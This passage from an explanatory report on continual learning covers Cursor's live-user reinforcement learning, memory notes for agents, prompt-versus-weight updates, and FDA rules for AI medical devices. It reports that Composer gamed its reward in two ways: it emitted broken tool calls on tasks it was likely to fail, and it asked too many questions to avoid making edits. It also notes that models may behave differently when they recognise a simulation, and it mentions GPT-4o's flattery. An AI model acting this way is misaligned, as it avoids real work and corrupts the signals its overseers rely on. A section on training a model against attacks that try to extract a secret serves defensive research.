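which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so training favours showing the first and not the second. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

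### Why fresh data matters

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. "Policy" is the term for a model that chooses actions, and the method estimates how to change the weights from

average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the output)

This makes outputs with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The estimate is correct only if the outputs in the average come from the model being trained. Researchers call such data on-policy. Once an update changes the weights, the data already collected is slightly out of date because it came from an older model.

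Training on stale data can overshoot. Suppose a model writes edits of around 200 lines when users would prefer 100. Users react better to its shorter edits, and an update brings the typical length down to 100. If the developer trains on the same reactions again, the length may fall to 50, because that data still links shorter edits with better reactions. Reactions to the updated model would have shown that 100 was about right.

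Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, derive a limit on this error for their own method, which learns from stored conversations:

error in the gradient ≤ 2 × G × D

Here G is the largest gradient that any single piece of text can produce. D measures how differently the old and new models write, from 0 if they write identically to 1 if they never write the same thing. If D is 0.05, the error is at most a tenth of G. A developer keeps D small by updating the model often, in small steps, and collecting new data each time.

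In principle, a developer can also correct for stale data by weighting each output by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But this weight is the product of the ratios for every token in the output. If the new model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the output's weight is about 21,000, and a few such outputs can dominate the average.

Cursor therefore releases new versions of Tab quickly. The company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

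### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent. It takes a request, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Most of its training uses simulated coding sessions, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Their post of 26 March 2026 describes a further stage of training with real users:

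1. Cursor serves a checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.
2. It collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with that checkpoint.
3. Its software turns their reactions into reward signals.
4. The training system calculates a change to all the weights and applies it.
5. Automatic tests check the new version for significant regressions. They include CursorBench, the company's own benchmark of software engineering tasks.
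6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Sending the weights to the serving machines could slow it down, because a copy of Composer 2, a later version, is about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explains in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that many weights don't change in a given training step. Sending only the differences can therefore make the transfer about 20 times smaller. ByteDance's recommender saves time in the same way.

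Cursor reported these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay before a response) | −10.3% |

Cursor gave no sample size or margin of error, and didn't say how many updates the comparison covered. If the changes are relative and users had been keeping 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. Some of the drop in complaints could come from faster responses. The reward may also have included the same reactions that the test measured. If so, the test is weak evidence of better code, much as thumbs-up ratings were weak evidence that GPT-4o's update was good for users.

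### Why simulated training still comes first

Training on real users is inefficient because each request produces only one attempt. In a simulation, the developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. A reward of 0.6 is poor if the average for that task is 0.9, but very good if the average is 0.2. With a single attempt, the training system can't easily separate the quality of the work from the difficulty of the request. Cursor needs very large batches of interactions to average out this noise.

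Waiting for on-policy data also leaves processors idle. In simulated training, Cursor avoids this by letting the model attempt new tasks while the training machines work on earlier results. Dzhulgakov estimates that using slightly stale data reduces learning by a few percent, but that the better use of the processors more than makes up for it. With real users, Cursor keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy and accepts the idle time.

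A failed experiment in a simulation wastes computing time, and one with a real user also wastes the user's time. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, points out that people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore uses simulations to teach reasoning and tool use, and live training, which Dzhulgakov calls the "cherry on top", to improve a model that is already good.

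### Two loopholes in the reward

Composer hacked its reward through at least two loopholes. One involved tool calls, the commands a model writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding every training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data.

A simple reward shows why. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call had no effect because Cursor discarded it. This indirectly favored broken calls, because each penalty for a failed attempt makes such attempts less likely and other outputs more likely, including broken calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

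Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score, while asking a question instead carried no penalty. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward kept it from asking too often. Through its monitoring, Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and it changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Without that change, the rate would have dropped steeply.

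In both cases the model could avoid a penalty by not doing the work, but someone who asks an agent to fix a program expects it to try. Tab's reward is also zero when it does nothing, but that is deliberate, because nobody has asked Tab for a suggestion.

### Whether users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores reactions. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" about the training system.

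This argument has some merit. Cassano says that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that it doesn't use in the real product. Training on real sessions removes this difference between training and use. Users would also soon get tired of an agent that only asks questions.

But Cursor's argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both episodes the reward didn't. The company says it found the excess of questions through monitoring, but doesn't say how it found the broken calls. Neither account shows that users' complaints exposed the problem.

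Users are even less likely to expose a fault that they don't notice or that pleases them. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but has a security hole. The programmer keeps the code and doesn't complain, so the reward is high. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the hole might go unnoticed for months. Confident explanations of poor code could also earn a good reaction.

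Whether an edit stays in the code is still a better signal than a thumbs-up, because people often run the code and find some of its faults. Counting edits that survive for weeks would be even better, but the data would be stale by then.

### A faster release cycle

Composer's weights are still fixed between checkpoints, and all users of a checkpoint get the same weights. If a programmer corrects Composer in the morning, the correction may influence a version released that afternoon, but only as a tiny part of billions of tokens. Cursor was also exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work, which would let a company's habits have more influence.

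Cursor still tests each version before release, which Microsoft couldn't do with what Tay learned during the day. The tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle along with data collection and training, so they can include thousands of automatic coding tasks but not a week of trial use.

Some faults take longer than a few hours to appear. OpenAI needed about two days to see that GPT-4o had become too flattering. In that time Cursor could release nine more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. Its engineers would then have to find which version introduced the fault and whether later ones had made it worse. But each version differs only slightly from the last, and a correction can reach users the same day.

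Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If each new version were 0.1% worse than the previous one at some rare task, tests would probably miss the difference. After 100 versions, or about three weeks, the loss would be nearly 10%. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline. Cursor hasn't said whether it does this.

### Which feedback justifies a lasting change

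A programmer may reject an edit because it is wrong or because its style is unfamiliar, and the simplest reward would treat both complaints alike. In a paper that appeared in August 2026, Li and colleagues separate the two before training by having a language model split each message into single points and compare each point with the original task.

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the latest date in a list and then replies with three comments:

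| Comment | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It returns the earliest date." | Fix | Every correct answer must return the latest date |
| "Put a comment on each line." | Spec | A function without comments can also be correct |
| "Now write an email to my team." | Null | This is a separate request |

A point is a Fix, and justifies changing the model's default behaviour, if an answer can't fully satisfy the original task without the requested property. If an answer can do so without it, the point is a Spec, which should affect later answers only where it is relevant. Ambiguous or conflicting comments are also Null, and the model learns nothing from them.

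By this test, most feedback doesn't justify a change for everyone. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null, though the exact shares depend on the model's judgement.

Li and colleagues train a separate adapter for each of the first two categories. The first, called the Generalist, learns to answer as the original model would if the Fix were in its prompt. A penalty discourages other changes to its behaviour. The second, called the Specialist, receives the task and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or generates instructions for changing it, which the Generalist uses to revise the answer once.

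They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives results for Ministral3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. MemoryBench tests learning from simulated users. The IFEval and AlpacaEval results come from training on real conversations. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval compares the quality of its answers with another model's.

| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
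|---|---|---|---|
| No training on feedback | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full method | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Whole message gets one category | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Categories assigned without seeing the task | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Fix and Spec both change the default | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Spec ignored | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist never trained to keep an answer | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Making optional preferences the default worked about as well as ignoring them. The preferences helped only when the model also learned when to apply them. The IFEval score in the last row is eight points lower than without training on feedback, probably because the Specialist kept changing answers that already followed the instructions.

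The gains were smaller on new requests from real conversations, where the share of answers that a judging model preferred to the original ones rose by only about one point. Poor feedback may be part of the reason. Simulated users' first feedback was relevant, specific and actionable in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. Developers who test a method only on simulated users will probably overestimate how much it can learn from real ones.

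The experiment also included only two rounds of training, and the second used simulated reactions to the updated model. Cursor's cycle allows more than 30 rounds a week. Cursor also has much more data, which should average out preferences that differ from person to person, but a preference that most users share can still become the default for those who don't share it. Cassano declined to discuss Composer 2's reward, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor separates corrections from preferences.

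### Cursor since March 2026

Cursor's later models have relied mainly on conventional training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on text and code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May (Chowdhry, *Cursor*, 2026). Like Composer 2, it started from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's tools.

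On 8 July Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which Axios describes as a model for coding and other agent work. Cursor helped train it and supplied trillions of tokens, including real interactions between programmers and agents. Those interactions still influenced the weights, but through a large new release rather than an update every few hours.

AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August. The product took its new name on 30 November. It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. Before the sale, Cassano expected to lengthen it because an agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback less often. That feedback should be more informative, since the user judges finished work instead of a single edit.

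## Agents with fixed weights that learn by keeping notes

Cursor used programmers' reactions to train new weights several times a day. A cheaper way to learn from use is to keep the weights fixed and have the agent write notes that it can read when a similar task comes up. Notes have helped agents a good deal with recurring situations, but there is less evidence that they help with new ones. Researchers disagree about whether notes can replace learning in the weights.

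### What fixed weights cost

A model's weights hold no knowledge from after its training cutoff, though search can supply later facts. Fixed weights also keep a model from getting better at its work. According to Gradient Flow, a deployed system is often "no better on day 500 than it was on day one".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had this problem while building small AI tools for his show. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model. The model's first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it the result. Its next suggestions can then be good because his rewrites are part of the input, but in a new session he has to start again. He kept paying a person to tidy up transcripts, which Claude 4 Opus could technically do, because he couldn't get the model to learn his preferences.

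A correction also stays with the person who made it. If a thousand companies use the same agent and it misreads a common kind of invoice, each company has to discover the error for itself. The developer can train the next release on these corrections, but that takes time, and the developer wouldn't want to put one company's private rules into weights that its competitors also use.

### Notes from a simulated bank

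In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether notes can make up for an agent's fixed weights. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used, so they had an interest in a good result, but they published the outcome of every attempt.

Their agents worked for an imaginary bank in a benchmark called τ-bench, where another model, GPT-5.2, played the customers. The bank's rules fill about 700 documents, and the agent has to search for the ones it needs. It succeeds if its actions leave the bank's database in the right state. Leading models solve only about 25% of the tasks on a single attempt, and about 40% even when the system prompt includes the crucial documents.

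Feedback became notes in these steps:

1. The agent talks to the customer. It can search its notes as well as the bank's documents, and a reminder tells it to do so before it takes any important action.
2. When the conversation ends, a program checks the database and tells the agent whether it succeeded.
3. In one version of the experiment, the agent learns nothing more than that. After a success it writes down the action that worked. After a failure it writes down what to avoid, since it doesn't know the right answer.
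4. In the other version, an agent that failed also receives the correct actions, much as an employee might from a supervisor. It then writes a rule of the form "WHEN the customer does this, THEN do that".
5. The software rejects a rule from step 4 if it leaves out an essential detail, such as an amount or the name of a product.

The agents used the open-weight model Mistral Large or Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Each agent began with no notes and went through the full list of 97 tasks four times. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

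| Model | Feedback for the notes | First attempt | Fourth attempt | At least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No notes | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Correct actions after a failure | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No notes | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct actions after a failure | 26 | 48 | 62 |

Without notes, the agents were hardly better on the fourth attempt than on the first. Over all four attempts, Mistral's success rate was 6.4% without notes, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received corrections. Corrections raised Sonnet's rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

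Agents can also learn from each other's notes. Mistral solved 28.9% of the tasks when it read Sonnet's finished notes, compared with 24% on its fourth attempt with its own. The 24% is a fairer baseline than the 17.0% that Tablan and colleagues use, which is an average that includes the first attempt, when Mistral had barely begun its notes. Sonnet, the stronger model, also improved when it read Mistral's notes, from 24.8% to 31.4%. A company could therefore let all its agents share one set of notes, and keep the notes when it changes models.

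### What the notes left unsolved

Even with corrections, Mistral never solved 65 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet never solved 35. After its first failure on each of these, the agent received the right actions and an instruction to write them down, but it failed three more times. The published results don't separate the causes. Carrying out the task must be part of the difficulty, because models also fail most of the tasks when given the right documents. Some tasks require the agent to persuade the customer to do something, and knowing the correct action may not be enough for that.

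Success with a note was not very reliable either. After Mistral with corrections solved a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. Without notes the figure was 61%, though those were mostly tasks the model found easy. Sonnet did better, at 83% with notes and 70% without. Some tasks went worse with notes. Sonnet solved one of them on three of four attempts without notes and on none with them. With so many tasks this may be chance, but a misleading note could have the same effect.

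Tablan and colleagues reasonably argue that the notes are more than an answer key, because each conversation is different and the agent has to recognise the situation before a rule can help it. But their results suggest that lessons from some of the 97 tasks didn't help with others. When an agent first tried the later tasks on the list, it already had notes from most of the earlier ones, yet it did only about as well on first attempts as an agent without notes, 9 against 6 for Mistral and 26 against 22 for Sonnet. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. A real help desk might have more overlap between cases.

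Real feedback is also worse than the feedback in this experiment, which was always immediate and correct. If a customer accepted a wrong answer or a supervisor "corrected" a right one, the agent would store a false rule.

### Why a correct note can fail

A note helps only if the agent searches for it, the search returns it, the agent recognizes that it applies, and the agent follows it correctly. If each step succeeds 85% of the time, all four succeed only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). The 85% is invented, but the calculation shows how a good note can fail so often.

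Relevant notes can be hard to find because the agent may describe a situation in different words from the note, so the memory system stores each note with a question that a future agent might ask. But two situations can look alike and need different actions. Suppose one note tells the agent to offer card A to a frequent traveller, and another tells it to offer card B. The agent has to find the difference between the two cases, perhaps that the second customer refused to pay an annual fee, and merge the notes into one rule with a condition for each card. If it picks the wrong difference, it may offer both kinds of customer the wrong card.

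Notes can also become outdated. The instructions in the experiment forbid an agent to contradict or weaken a rule that feedback has confirmed. This prevents the agent from wrongly revising good rules, but it would also preserve an outdated rule if the bank changed its fees. The system has a background process for resolving conflicts, and the agent's instructions give the bank's documents priority over its notes. The bank's rules never changed during the experiment, so it doesn't test how well these safeguards work.

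Input length is another limit, because the model sees only the notes that fit into its input, however many are stored. Some models accept very long inputs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the limit of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at roughly two million tokens, or 25 novels. But agents that work for hours usually have to summarise earlier work, and a summary can leave out the important part. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together because the summary didn't say why they had made it. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which such summarising lost 60% of the facts.

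An agent also uses computation every time it reads its notes. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so reading a note in three conversations takes about as much as one training pass over it. Training takes many passes, and a provider can keep the cache for text that never changes, so notes usually take less computation. Gradient Flow reports that several start-ups are nevertheless betting on compressing information an agent uses constantly into the system, instead of having the model reread it in each session.

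Some skills can't be put into words, and this limit of notes is the hardest to measure. Patel compares notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No student would learn to play that way. The analogy is a little unfair, because playing the saxophone takes trained muscles and a language model's work is mostly text. His video editors are a better example. They improved by noticing many small things about what his audience likes. Dan Biderman, who works on AI memory at the start-up Engram, makes a similar point in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. He thinks people should never give up taking notes, but says they also return to work the next day with some trace of what they did before.

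### Notes and training on the same tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) examined when an agent needs more than notes by comparing eight ways of updating the small model Qwen3-8B. Two change only text. GEPA has a model criticise the results of a system prompt and rewrite the prompt, then keeps the versions that score best. ACE adds or removes entries in a list of advice. Four others train all the weights, and the last two add a small trained component or make temporary changes.

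In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved quickly on finance, by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE had the same problem to a lesser degree. Self-distillation was the most stable method. It trains the model on new examples while pulling it towards the answers its previous version would have given, and it was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

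GEPA's loss is weaker evidence about notes in general than it seems, because the method carried a single prompt from stage to stage and rewrote it for the current task. The three tasks also required different answer formats, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could ruin the finance score even if the model could still do the calculations. A system that stored a separate note for each task would avoid much of this problem, but only if it retrieved the right note.

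The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good method should learn the new facts and leave the unchanged ones alone. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 24% in the last of three stages, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 30% to 15%. According to the paper, the best method overall was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. It improved on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones.

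The evidence for that ranking is thin. GRPO's average gain was 1.6 points on sets of 50 questions, which is less than one question per set. Many of the Wikipedia changes were also only new formatting or reordered lists. The researchers repeated the test with real changes only and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Self-distillation then did no harm to unchanged facts, but the model didn't learn the new ones either. GRPO still did well, scoring about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. So the harm to old facts came largely from poor data, but new facts were still hard to learn.

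In the third test, the feedback was mostly noise. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. Training with GRPO made its predictions worse on both past and future years. If a careful reading of a report predicts the direction correctly 55% of the time, reinforcement learning rewards the careful answer in 55% of cases and the opposite answer in 45%. Most of the updates therefore cancel out, and an unlucky streak can push the model toward wrong answers. The text methods also did poorly on future years. GEPA mainly added generic advice about financial analysis.

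Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years towards the end of the sequence. But few future years were left by then, and each had only 50 test reports. Coin tosses would get at least 31 out of 50 right about 6% of the time, and the paper compared eight methods, so one of them could have scored this high by chance.

The last test was the most like an agent's ordinary work. Models carried out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Giving a 32-billion-weight Qwen model a list of advice from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training an eight-billion-weight model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate on these chains from 0% to 40.0%. The two approaches used different models and different sources of experience, so the figures don't show which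 is better.

### Learning to resist attacks

Training had a clearer advantage in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which gave Qwen3-8B system prompts with several rules, such as keeping a code word secret. Another model tried to trick it into breaking a rule, with up to three tries per scenario, and learned from its failures. A program judged whether Qwen3-8B had kept to its rules. Qwen3-8B went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and learned from each as it went.

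One version learned from notes that the software added to its system prompt after each scenario, giving the attack, the verdict and some feedback. The other three trained a LoRA adapter while the model stayed in use. Two of these learned from scores alone. The third used self-distillation, in which the teacher was a slowly changing copy of the model with the feedback in its prompt. The table shows how often the model followed its rules, averaged over nine runs.

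| Method | Groups it hadn't reached yet | All groups, at the end | Loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Notes in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| Training on scores (REINFORCE++) | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| Training on scores (PPO) | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The notes didn't help, although they contained much the same feedback as self-distillation used, including the advice that the system prompt takes absolute priority over the user. Resisting a clever attack may be a skill that a model can't easily learn from a description.

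But these notes were crude. They recorded past attacks without drawing rules from them, and the model got all of them at once instead of only the relevant ones. When the prompt grew beyond 20,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest records. Filling a small model's prompt with messages designed to mislead it could easily do harm. The bank agents' rules were shorter and more selective, and the result might have been closer if Fallah and colleagues had used similar notes.

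The experiment also shows roughly how quickly a model can learn in its weights. Each scenario took 30 to 60 seconds, so 100 in a row would take less than two hours, and training ran at the same time on a second GPU. The system learned so much from so few scenarios by using each conversation many times. With self-distillation, it kept conversations for up to 50 updates, and discarding them after one update lowered the final score from 75.2% to 45.3%. Reuse has a limit because the data becomes stale. With REINFORCE++, performance improved when the system kept conversations for up to 25 updates but collapsed at 50.

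### Changing the prompt and the weights together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* argues that there is "no good reason" to restrict learning to either text or weights, and tests a method that alternates between them. First, GEPA writes a set of four or eight prompts that suit the current tasks. Next, reinforcement learning updates the weights six times, while the model attempts each problem under several of the prompts. Then GEPA revises the prompts for the changed model, and the cycle repeats.

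The idea is that the prompts can hold what is specific to a task, such as a useful checklist, so the weights need to change less. Most of the experiments again used Qwen3-8B. The combined method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many training steps when predicting a program's output and when checking facts across several documents. On mathematics, it needed 1.4 times fewer steps. Total computation doesn't fall by the same factor, because writing and testing the prompts also takes computation.

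| Test | Weights only | Prompts and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Program output, estimated final accuracy | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics, estimated final accuracy | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Fact checking, estimated final accuracy | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Fact checking, learned after physics | 19.9% | 24.2% |
| Program output, learned after fact checking | 21.1% | 39.8% |

The first three rows come from curves fitted to the results, so they are partly extrapolations. The last two rows matter more for a system that has to keep learning. In the physics test, both models received the same ordinary reinforcement learning on fact checking and differed only in how they had learned physics. When mathematics replaced physics, the model trained by updating weights alone fell to almost 0% on fact checking within 40 steps and stayed there. The model trained by the combined method learned fact checking about as well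 as a model with no earlier training.

In the last row, a single run switched to a new kind of task every 200 steps. Updating the weights alone raised the model's score on program output by at most 2.6 points, while the combined method raised it by 21.3, probably because its weights had changed less. At the same score, the combined method's next-token probabilities were up to 70% closer to the original model's, by a standard measure called KL divergence.

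This explains why GEPA could do so badly in one paper and so well in another. A prompt works well for holding what a model needs at the moment, but not for storing everything it has learned. The benefits also lasted after the researchers removed the prompts, and on other kinds of task the model then did about as well as the one trained only by updating its weights. However, a program could check the answers to all the tasks in the table, which is true of few user requests.

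### Whether fixed weights hold AI back

Patel's June 2025 essay made continual learning a widely debated topic. He called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" and predicted that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as humans do, for any white-collar work. In December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that progress would be gradual and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

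Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that "all learning is continual" and that it is the AI field that has become weird. He and Javed, his former student, have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need updating.

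That is a good argument against a system that never changes. It doesn't show that the weights have to change, since a new note about a bank's fees is also an update. The argument is stronger for robots, which encounter many more situations than anyone can describe in text. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with methods he has helped develop. If he is right, the main technical objection to learning in the weights would disappear. So far there is little sign of a cure for language models, judging by O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on small ones.

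Others expect the problem to be easier, or less important. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, called it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He agreed that current language models are hopeless at it without better memory features, but expected progress from giving them more of the right information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to Patel in *dwarkesh patel on continual learning* that models would transform the world even without continual learning, because people would build around what the models can do.

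Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm* makes this case most fully. Models need about a million times as much data as people to learn something in training, but the developer only has to do that training once for billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session. If it can take in months of material and keep using it well, nobody needs to change the weights.

The experiments give this view some support. Corrections removed about 20% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures, compared with 11% of Mistral Large's, so notes may become more useful as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The case for updating weights rests mostly on models with eight billion weights, which may be unusually bad at using a long prompt. Training also failed in some of these tests, and no method did well on all of them.

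Still, none of the results suggests that notes already do what Patel wants from an employee. Notes helped the bank agents in situations they had seen before but hardly at all in new ones. Frequent releases can spread a correction that many users need, but one person's taste would barely affect the shared weights. A personal adapter could hold that taste if a few months of one person's reactions contain enough information to train it.

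New designs may eventually let a model update some of its weights during use. Transformer describes Google's Titans, in which the main model stays frozen while a small memory module changes its own weights when something unexpected happens. Google later built HOPE, a related model whose layers learn at different speeds. It has at most 1.3 billion weights, and its tests didn't cover learning new skills in real use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said its designers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data and work out for itself what problem to solve.

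Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated his complaint that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems", which are some of the most famous in mathematics, "but it can’t be my video editor".

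The two positions are compatible. A model working on a proof can find most of what it needs in its weights and its input, and a program can check the result. A video editor has to learn what one person and one audience like from feedback that is slow and often vague. Patel now thinks AI research is more like mathematics, because researchers can measure whether a new model is better. If so, AI that can't yet learn on the job could speed up the research that leads to more general systems, including ones that can. On this view, fixed weights limit which jobs a model can take over but may not slow AI progress much.

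Douglas's prediction for 2026 looks too optimistic if Patel's experience is typical. But Patel is only one podcaster, and the experiments were much shorter than the six months he would expect a human editor to take to learn his preferences. A better test would give many people the same strong model for several months, some with notes and others with a personal adapter, and then compare how much the model still had to learn from each person.

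## Medical software and the rules for models that change after approval

A company can give its staff personal adapters without outside approval, but one that sells diagnostic software needs a regulator's approval first, and often again for each important change. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged while in use.

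Fixed weights suit this approach because a test result applies only to the version tested. A retrained model may well be better, but it has to be tested before anyone can know that.

### What a fixed model loses

A model whose weights are fixed can become less accurate when the hospital using it changes. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on earlier years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and tested them on later years. Performance fell most after the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008. One model that predicted which patients would die lost 29 percentage points of AUC, the ranking score that ByteDance used for ad clicks. That would take a model from 85%, for example, to 56%, little better than a coin toss.

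Much of this loss occurred because the old and new systems stored the same measurement under different codes, so a model trained on the old codes couldn't use the new ones. When the researchers grouped the codes into clinical concepts, such as heart rate, the loss shrank to 6 points. A hospital could have avoided most of the loss by translating the model's input, but fixing the rest would probably have required retraining. These were research models, and a change of record system is unusually abrupt, so approved products may lose accuracy more slowly.

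Scanners and medical practice change too. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, its review of a program that analyses lung scans, warns that the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and that the results may not hold for modern equipment. Doctors had also revised the relevant diagnostic guidelines since the test. FDA authorised the program but required a follow-up study with modern scans.

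### Approving changes in advance

FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker gets specified future changes approved along with the device. FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA completed its guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), two years later, and the current version (2025) dates from August 2025. A plan is optional and has three parts:

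- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will carry out the change, and whether every copy of the device will get the same one.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the results that each change must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, against the device as it was before any of them.

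Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release a new version without another application if the change is on the list, follows the protocol and passes the tests. Any other change falls under the ordinary rules, which usually require a new application.

FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The plan for changing the system lets the maker speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The maker can therefore release a retrained model that is 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. But it has to apply again to use the system with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't cover changes to the dose.

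Setting the criteria in advance keeps a maker from choosing a favorable test after seeing the results. But the criteria cover only the problems that people thought of. A plan written for GPT-4o before April 2025 might well have left out flattery, as OpenAI's launch tests did.

### Fibresolve's plan and its second version

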